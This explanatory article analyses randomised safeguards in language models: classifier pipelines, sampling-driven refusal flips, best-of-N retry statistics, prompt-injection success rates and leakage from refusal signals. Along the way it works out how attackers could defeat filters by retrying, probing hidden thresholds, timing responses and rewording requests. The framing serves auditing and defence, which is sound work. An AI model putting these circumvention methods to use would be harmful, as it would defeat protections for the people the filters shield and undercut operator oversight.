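# Randomised safety mechanisms in AI systems and what their outputs leak

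## Where chance enters a safeguard and what an outsider can observe

A randomised safeguard is a safety mechanism in an AI system whose response to the same request can differ by chance. The systems covered here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their safeguards are the filters and trained habits that keep a model from helping with, for instance, a computer break-in or a dangerous pathogen. Much of the randomness is a side effect of how language models work, because the software draws the words of every answer at random, including those of a refusal. Designers add some of it on purpose, by blocking at random, adding noise to a score or keeping a randomly drawn key secret, in the hope of making it harder for outsiders to map what the system allows. Both kinds of randomness sometimes let a harmful request through, and the responses can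 still reveal information about what the operator wanted to hide.

### The path of a request

A common arrangement places one filter before the model and another after it. The input filter, a separate classifier, scores the incoming request for harmfulness and stops it if the score exceeds a threshold. If the request passes, the model generates an answer. The output filter scores that answer, often while it is still streaming to the sender, and can cut it off partway. The sender receives whatever remains, along with some data about how the request ended.

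Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe several versions of this pipeline that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest pairs an input filter with a streaming output filter. A later one uses a single classifier that scores the request first, and then the growing answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. Running these classifiers takes extra computation, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the original system, put at 23.7%. A further version therefore works in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second that needs more, and only the second can refuse.

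When a safeguard uses classifiers to filter inputs and outputs, chance enters as the model generates its response. A classifier computes the same score for the same text, apart from rounding errors, and Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds by calibration, in one case so that the filter flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An input filter of this kind treats a repeated request the same way each time. The output filter also applies a fixed rule, but its decisions vary because the text it checks differs from one attempt to the next. An auditor who sees the output filter block a request one day and pass it the next therefore can't yet conclude that the filter itself is random.

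The draw itself works as follows. At each position the model assigns every token i in its vocabulary a number z_i, the logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities with the help of a temperature τ:

P(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A language model draws one token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and all earlier tokens. An unlikely early token can therefore change the rest of the answer.

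Suppose an answer can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the logit of "Sorry" is higher by 3. At temperature τ = 1, the answer opens with "Sure" 4.7% of the time. This rises to 18% at τ = 2 and falls to 0.25% at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for model interfaces, allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and includes a second control, top_p, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen cumulative probability. With top_p at 0.9, the answer could not open with "Sure" at τ = 1, because "Sorry" alone has 95.3% of the probability. It still could at τ = 2, where "Sorry" has only 82%.

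Senders used to choose these settings, but on many recent models they no longer can. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 dropped temperature and top_p, and according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a restriction on sampling parameters in Claude Opus 5 also applies to Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both parameters unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. On such models the sender cannot turn the randomness off or increase it, so an outsider can measure the refusal rate only at the setting the operator chose.

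### Accidental randomness

Sampling alone can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Larsen used another model to label the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. On average, the label changed between seeds for 19.4% of requests at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0.

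Some of this variation is noise in the labelling. The judge occasionally gave different labels to identical texts, and on the two models that two judges had both labelled, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen counted only the responses on which they agreed. Not every flip ends in a harmful answer, either. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the four-model average from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the 15 requests about self-harm rarely flipped. The models are small and had no filters around them, so the percentages are weak evidence about a frontier system. It seems safe to conclude that sampled refusal exists and that it is concentrated in borderline requests.

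The flips at temperature 0 are unexpected because greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, traces this kind of variation to server load. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, changes that order. When two candidate tokens are nearly level, the rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the answer then differs. The lab sent one question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though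 in a separate speed test the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, finds that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter. Temperature 0 makes a lucky retry rarer but does not rule one out.

### Fresh draws and fixed secrets

A safeguard that is deliberately random can make a new draw for every query (fresh randomness) or draw once and keep reusing the hidden result (a fixed secret). With fresh randomness, a filter might block every request scoring above 0.8, pass every request below 0.4 and toss a coin for those in between. With a fixed secret, the operator might instead draw a single threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 and use it for months. If a sender keeps repeating a request that scores 0.6, the first filter sometimes blocks it and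 sometimes passes it, while the second gives the same outcome every time.

For most practical purposes, calibrated thresholds like those of Cunningham and colleagues belong with the fixed secrets. Although they are not drawn at random, an outsider still has to find an unknown value that does not change during the search.

### What the sender can observe

The plainest signal is the decision itself, which often shows which component made it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases: a classifier stop, which arrives as a normal response with a machine-readable mark; an error code, when the input fails validation; and a refusal that the model itself wrote, which is ordinary text. A sender can therefore tell a sampled refusal from a classifier stop without any analysis. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier stop comes with a short explanation,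 the token counts and, if the refusal maps to a named policy area, the name of that area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The stop can come before any output or partway through an answer, which hints at whether the request or the answer triggered the classifier.

| Signal | What reaches the sender | Over repeats of one request |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Answer, error, written refusal or classifier stop | With fresh randomness, the share of refusals settles towards the true rate; with a fixed rule on a fixed input, nothing changes |
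| Wording | The text itself, or a short explanation after a stop | Sampled text varies; Anthropic warns that its explanations are not stable either, so a change there may mean nothing |
| Logprobs | The log-probability of a token, on interfaces that return it | Nearly constant, so one response can show what many decisions would only estimate |
| Visible reasoning | The model's working, a summary of it, or nothing | Varies with each sample |
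| Delay | Time to the first token and to the last | Varies with server load; the average settles |
| Length | Token counts, and any partial output before a stop | Varies with the sampled text |

Operators have narrowed several of these channels. OpenAI withdraws logprobs under the same condition as temperature, and Anthropic by default omits the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, returning a summary only on request. Other features add channels. Anthropic offers a fallback that reruns a refused request on a second model, and if the first model declines before producing any output, the wait for the first byte includes the time spent on the declined attempt. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that also ask for the fallback go straight to the model that answered. Repeated requests under that setting are therefore not independent, and an auditor who treats them as independent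 will get the refusal rate wrong.

### Retrying and learning

A randomised safeguard can fail even when its responses reveal nothing about any hidden quantity. Suppose a filter blocks each harmful request with probability 0.95, independently of everything else. An attacker who is allowed to keep sending the same request can get through without skill or memory. Each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, so the first success takes 20 attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success rises with every attempt.

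With a secret threshold, by contrast, a request that is refused once is refused every time it is repeated. But each response shows which side of the threshold the request's score falls on. An adaptive attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier responses, can use requests with different scores to narrow down the threshold's value. Once the attacker has done this, keeping requests just below the threshold works every time.

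Fixing one failure can cause the other. If the operator stores each decision and returns it whenever the same request is repeated, verbatim retries become useless, but the stored toss is now a fixed secret that an attacker can probe with variants of the request. In practice the two attacks also work together, because learning a little about which requests have a higher p reduces the number of retries needed. An audit that checks only for leakage would find no fault in the 0.95 filter.

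### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Learning needs a unit. The uncertainty about a fair coin that has landed out of sight is one bit. For a quantity that takes its values with probabilities q_i, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i

which gives 1 for the fair coin and 0.29 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, because an observer could already guess that one fairly well. Scholten and colleagues use the same formula to measure how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. A secret threshold that is equally likely to sit at any of 1,024 positions has an entropy of 10 bits. One yes-or-no decision conveys at most one bit, so nobody can be sure of finding that threshold with fewer than ten decisions, however clever the questions.

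Most responses convey less than a bit because they are noisy. Suppose someone sees the hidden fair coin and reports on it by randomised response, giving the real result with probability t and otherwise tossing a second fair coin and reporting that. At t = 0.5 the report is right 75% of the time, and it lowers the listener's uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. Leakage here means the average reduction, 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information between the coin and the report. At t = 0.1 the report is right 55% of the time and leaks only 0.007 bits. Cutting t to a fifth reduces the leakage by a factor of about 26, because leakage is roughly proportional to t² when t is small.

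### Why averaging defeats noise

A single report that leaks 0.007 bits is nearly safe, but an attacker can ask for more reports. If the coin is flipped only once and each report has fresh noise, the majority of nine reports at t = 0.5 is wrong less than 5% of the time. At t = 0.1, reaching the same confidence takes about 270 reports. The total leakage never exceeds the one bit in the coin flip, but with enough reports the attacker learns most of it.

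If one observation has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of k independent observations has noise σ/√k. To tell apart two situations whose true averages differ by d, the attacker has to bring σ/√k well below d, so k has to grow in proportion to (σ/d)². With bell-shaped noise and both candidate averages known, an error probability δ of 5% takes about 11(σ/d)² queries. If a filter adds 20 milliseconds to some responses, and network and server noise has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, σ/d is 10 and the attacker needs about 1,100 queries. If the operator shortens the extra delay to 10 milliseconds, the attacker needs about 4,300. Doubling the noise has the same effect, but it also slows down every honest user.

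When an auditor estimates a refusal rate from k samples, the estimate exceeds the true rate by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Scholten and colleagues use this bound, which requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. For δ = 5%, the margin is 12 percentage points after 100 samples and 6 after 400.

All of this assumes that the safeguard draws new noise for each response. If it always uses the same noise for the same request, averaging the responses doesn't remove the noise, and the attacker has to vary the request instead.

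### The order of an assessment

1. Locate the randomness. Save one request and one answer, and run each filter on them repeatedly, apart from the model. If a filter's verdict on the saved text never changes, the variation in service comes from sampling, from server load or from routing. For any deliberate randomness, establish from the code whether the draw is fresh for each query or fixed.

2. Test retries. Send the same harmful requests many times at the settings that real senders get, and estimate p for each request separately, since an average over requests hides the few borderline ones that flip. This comes before any calculation of leakage because it can end the assessment: if ten attempts are enough, it hardly matters what the attacker might have learned.

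3. List the signals, using an ordinary account. The operator's logs contain scores that no sender receives, and they leave out delays that every sender can time.

4. Compute the leakage per query for each hidden quantity that would help an attacker, and convert it into a number of queries. The averaging rule gives a first estimate; Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily repeated samples tell two distributions apart, gives firmer bounds.

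5. Compare that number with the query budget, meaning the queries an attacker can make before cost, rate limits or bans stop them. Anthropic bills some refusals that arrive before any output, in order to disrupt circumvention at scale, and counts every refused request against the sender's rate limit. At the price of Claude Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 412 tokens costs about 0.4 cents, so the 1,100 queries of the timing example would come to less than five dollars. For short requests like these, rate limits and bans have to do nearly all the work.

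## Testing what repeated attempts achieve

A sender who can repeat a request needs only one harmful answer, so a high refusal rate on single attempts is weak reassurance. If each attempt gets through with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, S(100) is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Solving for k gives the number of attempts an attacker needs for a chosen chance of success s:

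k = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once and 299 for a 95% chance. When p is small, these numbers are about 0.7/p and 3/p, so an operator who halves p only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose half the requests in a test set never get through and the other half get through 2% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, each request in the second half has an 87% chance of having succeeded at least once (1 − 0.98^100), so the expected success rate over the whole set is 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. If every request had a 1% chance per attempt, the rate after 100 attempts would be 63%.

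Differences between requests always slow the growth like this. Requests with a high p succeed early, and further attempts on them add nothing. Using the average p in the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the success rate over the set, which can be very loose. If 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however long the attacker keeps trying. The average also doesn't give the odds for an attacker who wants one specific answer. In the half-and-half example, that attacker has either no chance or an 87% chance of success after 100 attempts.

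Estimating p for each request separately, putting each estimate into the formula and averaging the results has the opposite error, because it underestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. A request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 test attempts. The auditor then records p = 0 and predicts that the request will never get through, although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

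### A distribution for p

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid both errors by estimating how p is spread over the whole test set. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and mean α/(α + β). If α is below 1, as it often was in their experiments, the density piles up near p = 0.

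To find the share of requests that survive k attempts, one averages (1 − p)^k over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the answer is a ratio of the constants that make each density add up to 1:

1 − S(k) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) is close to k^(−α). Writing C for Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), this gives the growth law

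S(k) ≈ 1 − C k^(−α)

If every request has the same p, the surviving share shrinks by the same factor at every attempt. Under this power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share by a factor of 10^α. The requests that survive k attempts mostly have p below about 1/k, and the share of such requests in a Beta distribution is roughly proportional to k^(−α).

For α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the mean p is 9.1%. If every request had exactly that p, 100 attempts would succeed on 99.99% of them. Under the Beta distribution the figure is 74%, and 1,000 attempts raise it to 89%. From the same starting point, a smaller α means slower growth. (The paper remarks at one point that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

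To fit α and β, the auditor makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and picks the values under which those counts are most probable. The calculation allows for every p a request could have, so 0 successes in 100 is evidence of a small p and doesn't force it to zero. The estimator that did best in most of the experiments takes only α from the fit and starts from the success rate measured at n attempts:

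S(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) (n/k)^α

If 26% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 10% should survive 1,000.

### How well the prediction worked

Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used three attack methods: random changes to letters and capitals, a model trained to append text, and a reasoning model that rewrites the request. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and two different classifiers judged the answers. For each of the twelve combinations, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, and compared it with the rate they measured. SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline, which estimates p separately for each request, was off by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the twelve listed errors average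 1.66.)

For random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as judge, the measured rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the baseline 77.2%. Nine of the twelve SABER predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points, so an auditor would do well to add a margin to the prediction. Smaller samples still gave tolerable predictions, with an average error of 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 2.9 points when the researchers fitted the distribution to only 40 of the requests.

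The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes did worse than appended text on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. An operator who tests each attack only once may focus on defending against the less dangerous one.

SABER can overestimate the success of repeated attempts against a filter. It fits a Beta distribution, which assigns no probability to exactly p = 0, so its predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. That is wrong in the half-and-half example, and a deterministic input filter causes the same problem because it blocks the same text every time. If the attack leaves the text unchanged, the auditor can set the blocked requests aside, fit the distribution to the rest and scale the prediction down.

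Errors by the judge are harder to remove. A judge that mislabels one refusal in 1,000 as a success would produce a 63% success rate after 1,000 attempts, even against a model that never gave a harmful answer. The SABER experiments used the same judges for the measured rates as for the predictions, so the 1.66 points measure how well the method predicts a judge's labels, which can differ a good deal between judges. For random letter changes against Llama, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Larsen found that a judge labelled identical answers differently in 0.44% of pairs from one model and 3.61% from another. Having a person read the answers counted as successes would help, and the reading is manageable because one confirmed success per request is enough.

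### What a clean run rules out

Most evaluations used to test one greedy answer per request. Scholten and colleagues criticised this practice in 2024 and instead had three small models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B) each answer a harmful request 1,024 times. In every model, the average answer was more toxic than the greedy one. They also sampled from a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but sampled answers still contained facts it was meant to forget. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10%. The models are old, but the method applies to any system that samples its answers.

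For yes-or-no outcomes they use a standard upper bound on p. If n attempts have produced no success at all, it reduces to

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 5%, 100 clean attempts leave room for a p of up to 3.0%, and 1,024 leave room for 0.29%.

The bound is the value of p at which n attempts would all fail with probability δ, so by the repeat formula, the probability that at least one of another n attempts succeeds could be as high as 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, an auditor who has seen 100 clean attempts can't exclude a 95% chance that one of the next 100 gets through. To lower that figure to 10%, the auditor needs about 28 times as many clean attempts as the attacker can make, which is over 2,800 if the attacker has 100. SABER needs far fewer attempts per request because it pools information across requests, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

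Larsen's data illustrate the limits of small samples. With five seeds per temperature, the share of requests whose label changed ranged from 4.9% (Gemma 3 12B) to 12.0% (Qwen 3 8B) at temperature 0, and from 12.6% (Gemma) to 23.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) at temperature 1.0. Larsen also calculated how many queries an attacker would need to get a harmful answer by retrying. Among the 454 pairs of request and model with at least one harmful answer, the median was two queries, and 69% would give one within five.

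This is less alarming than it sounds, because the selection favours requests that readily produce harmful answers. A request with p = 1% has an 18% chance of producing a harmful answer in 20 runs, so most such requests drop out of the calculation. Many of the remaining requests get a harmful answer about half the time anyway. The data are therefore good evidence that retries work on borderline requests, but they give almost no information about the rare successes that a patient attacker would wait for.

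Larsen recommends at least three samples per request because, for Llama, the majority label of three samples matched the majority label of all 20 for 95% of requests. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to measure the typical label, but the majority label doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed by retrying. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the majority label is "refuse", yet an attacker who sends the request 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

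### What developers report

Developers publish success rates by number of attempts mainly for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. The attacker is someone other than the user, and gets another attempt whenever the model reads something the attacker wrote. Repetition has an effect that follows the same formula.

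Attack success rates can climb fast with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. VentureBeat cites figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same card reports no success in 200 attempts.

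A newer benchmark measures how often attacks succeed on one attempt and within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports rates of 0.2% and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table shows what the repeat formula would give if every target shared the one-attempt rate.

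| Model and test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | With one shared p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | above 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

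The measured rates are all below those in the last column, as expected if some targets are much harder than others. For Opus 4.5, even a Beta distribution that matches the rates for one and ten attempts overestimates the rate after 100, predicting about 85% when the measured rate is 63%. This suggests that attacks almost never succeed against a sizeable group of targets.

Unevenness can only slow the growth in the success rate, so an auditor can also calculate an upper limit for more attempts than the published figures cover. For Opus 5, a block of 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time. A hundred attempts make 6.7 such blocks, and 1 − 0.98^6.7 is 13%. The success rate after 100 attempts should therefore lie between 2% and 13%, provided the attacker keeps drawing from the same kinds of attack. An attacker who learns from the failures could exceed 13%.

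The 63% and 2.0% figures come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so the fall between them is not a reliable measure of progress over two model generations. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly saturated the older test. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because it uses one benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, claims results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

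A score of zero successful attacks should be interpreted as carefully as a clean run. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations browser agents encounter, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Many developers publish less than this. According to a VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score and Google has published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

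### Temperature zero

An operator who wants to stop retries from working can try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0. This helps when a request would otherwise get through 2% of the time, because it will usually meet the same refusal at every attempt. But a request that gets through 60% of the time may well produce the same harmful answer at every attempt. Larsen's results give no sign that temperature 0 makes the first attempt safer. The share of harmful answers was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because answers at that setting are less coherent.

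Some variation also survives because of rounding on the server. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers at temperature 0 for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Most of these differences don't change a refusal into a harmful answer, but a few may. (The temperature also affects how much each response leaks, which is a separate question.)

Rewording is the larger problem, because temperature 0 only fixes the answer to one exact prompt. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, and tested several models on the resulting set of about 10,000 prompts at temperature 0. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how sharply the refusal contradicted them. Mistral 7B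 and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the score passed the threshold for severe contradiction in 41% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's. Attackers could therefore gain much more from rewording on some models than on others with the same refusal rate. This evidence is indirect, because the score mixes several signals about the words and all the prompts were harmless.

The SABER experiments with random letter changes come closer to a real attack, because the text changes at every attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the attacks had succeeded on about 88% to 98% of the requests, depending on the model and the judge. The target models were also sampling their answers, so these figures don't separate the effect of changing the text from the effect of sampling a new answer. They do show that crude changes to the text don't hinder an attacker much.

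### One stored decision per request

If the randomness is deliberate, the operator can keep it and make each decision permanent. A keyed hash does this without a database. It turns a text and a secret key into a number that looks random and can't be predicted without the key, but is always the same for that text and key. A filter that should block 95% of certain requests can scale the number to between 0 and 1 and block the request if the result is below 0.95.

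Google's RAPPOR, a system from 2014 for collecting statistics from Chrome browsers, uses a similar idea to protect privacy. The browser applies randomised response to the user's true value once and saves the result as a "permanent" response. Each later report adds fresh noise to this permanent response. Google can average the reports to remove the fresh noise, but this recovers only the permanent response, which may be false.

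RAPPOR can rely on this because the party collecting the reports cannot rephrase the user's value and ask for a new permanent response. An attacker can reword a request to a filter, which gives it a new hash and so a new draw. If m wordings would all serve the attacker's purpose, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^m, the original formula with wordings in place of attempts. At p = 5%, 20 wordings give a 64% chance.

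The operator can make this harder by ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation before computing the hash, so that the simplest variations produce the same hash. Grouping requests by meaning would catch more variations, but it needs a classifier to decide which requests mean the same thing, and the attacker can then look for wordings that the classifier puts in another group. The stored decision also has to cover every random stage. If only the filter's decision is permanent, a request that passes the filter still reaches a model that samples its refusals, so retrying still works on the model.

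Storing decisions also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks a certain kind of harmless request 20% of the time. With fresh randomness, an honest user who tries three times is blocked all three times only 0.8% of the time. With stored decisions, one in five of these requests stays blocked, and the user has to guess that rewording might help. A harmful request whose wording happens to pass will pass every time and for everyone, so a single discovery can spread.

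Adding the account to the hash stops a successful wording from working for others, but it gives an attacker with several accounts one draw on each. Changing the key clears old mistakes but also gives each request a new draw. If the key changes daily and p is 5%, an attacker who sends the same request every day has a 79% chance of getting through within 30 days. Limits on accounts and on the number of requests are therefore also needed.

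A possible compromise is to store only the refusals, so that a request refused once stays refused but a lucky pass does not become permanent. If all users share the stored refusals, however, the repeat formula also applies to harmless requests. A harmless request with a 1% chance of refusal has a 63% chance of being permanently blocked by the time users have sent it 100 times, and the most popular requests would be blocked first. Storing refusals separately for each account avoids most of this damage, but gives an attacker one new draw for every account they open.

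## What a filter's decisions reveal and where to place the randomness

When a filter scores requests, its decision boundary is the set of requests whose score equals the threshold. Each decision gives some information about where that boundary lies.

Suppose the hidden quantity is a single threshold between 0 and 1, and the attacker can write requests with any score. Each decision then halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so finding it to within an error η takes about log₂(1/η) queries, or 7 for η = 1%. Someone who only sees decisions on randomly chosen requests needs on the order of 1/η of them, or 100, before some happen to land near the threshold. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) makes this comparison and shows more generally that any method for learning a classifier from examples the learner invents can also be used to copy a deployed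 classifier through its interface.

Real filters weigh many features of a request, so it takes many numbers to describe their boundaries. If an attacker needs d numbers, each to a precision of η, there are (1/η)^d possibilities, and identifying the right one takes d log₂(1/η) bits. For 384 numbers (a typical size for a small text encoder) and η = 1%, that is about 2,550 bits. Each decision reveals at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least about 2,550 queries to be sure of finding the boundary. Attackers can come close to this minimum for linear boundaries, since the best method that *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* cites needed roughly 2d log(1/η) queries.

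*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) uses the same reasoning to argue for the defence. A boundary that depends on training data and random choices unknown to the attacker can have high entropy, in which case the attacker needs many queries to learn it. However, an attacker who wants one harmful answer doesn't need to learn the whole boundary and can stop much earlier.

### Counting outcomes

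If a sender can tell m outcomes apart, one response conveys at most log₂ m bits. Two outcomes, "answered" and "refused", give at most one bit. Four outcomes (blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, answered) give up to two bits, and each policy area named in a refusal adds another outcome.

A response reaches this maximum only if all outcomes are equally likely, which they aren't on ordinary traffic. If 97% of requests get an answer and each kind of refusal accounts for 1%, a response conveys at most 0.24 bits on average, or 0.19 if the sender can't tell the refusals apart. But attackers choose requests whose outcome they can't predict, so an auditor should work with the maximum.

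A uniform refusal message has the same text, code and metadata whichever component stopped the request. It lowers the most an attacker can learn from each query from two bits to one, which by itself only doubles the minimum number of queries. More importantly, it stops attackers from solving one component at a time. Suppose a harmful request gets through only if it combines the right variation for each of three non-random components: the input filter, the model and the output filter. Each component has its own set of ten possible variations. An attacker who sees which component refused can find the right variations one at a time, in at most 28 attempts. With a uniform refusal, the attacker may have to try all 1,000 combinations. Real components are less independent than this, so the true gain is probably smaller.

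Giving every refusal the same wording is not enough to hide which filter acted. A partial answer that stops midway shows that the request passed the input filter, and a very fast refusal suggests that it didn't. To hide the first signal, the operator has to hold back the whole answer until the output filter has finished, which means giving up streaming.

A uniform message also leaves honest users unsure whether to resend a request or reword it. Resending makes sense after a sampled refusal, but rewording is the better choice after a classifier stop. Developers who build on the model also can't tell whether their own product is at fault. It seems sensible to report validation errors separately, since reporting a malformed file reveals nothing about the filter's boundary.

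A uniform refusal message harms appeals most, because people can't contest a reason they don't know. The operator can log the reason under a reference number, print that number in the refusal and let a reviewer explain the decision to the person who appeals. Each explained or reversed decision still reveals something about the filter, but at one bit per appeal and two appeals a week, collecting 2,550 bits would take more than 24 years. A uniform message is easiest to justify in the few policy areas where a single harmful answer would be serious, and hardest where many refusals are mistakes.

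### Withholding some decisions

An operator can also withhold the decision on some requests. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies which requests those should be. In the worked example, a fraud filter gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is below a hidden threshold b. The filter may reply "review needed" instead of giving its decision on 30% of ordinary traffic, and every decision it releases is true. The chance t of a real answer is therefore 0.7 on average.

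Under the coin-flip rule, the filter withholds 30% of decisions at random. Under the near-boundary rule, it withholds a decision exactly when the score is within w of b, with w chosen so that 30% of traffic falls in this band. If scores are spread evenly, w is 0.15.

The near-boundary rule is a stronger obstacle than the coin-flip rule to an attacker who knows the threshold b and wants the filter to accept something just below it. Under the near-boundary rule, the filter never accepts anything within w of b, however often the attacker tries. Under the coin-flip rule, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.7, so the attacker needs 1.43 attempts on average.

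The comparison is reversed for an attacker who doesn't know the threshold b. A coin-flip refusal to decide is equally likely for every possible b, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Under the near-boundary rule, a withheld decision shows that b is within w of the score the attacker just tried, while an ordinary decision shows only whether b is above or below that score.

Fresh randomness has the same weakness if the filter uses it only near the boundary. The filter in the earlier example tosses a fair coin only for scores between 0.4 and 0.8, so anyone who repeats a request and gets both outcomes knows that its score lies in that range. Sending a request in that range five times produces both outcomes 94% of the time.

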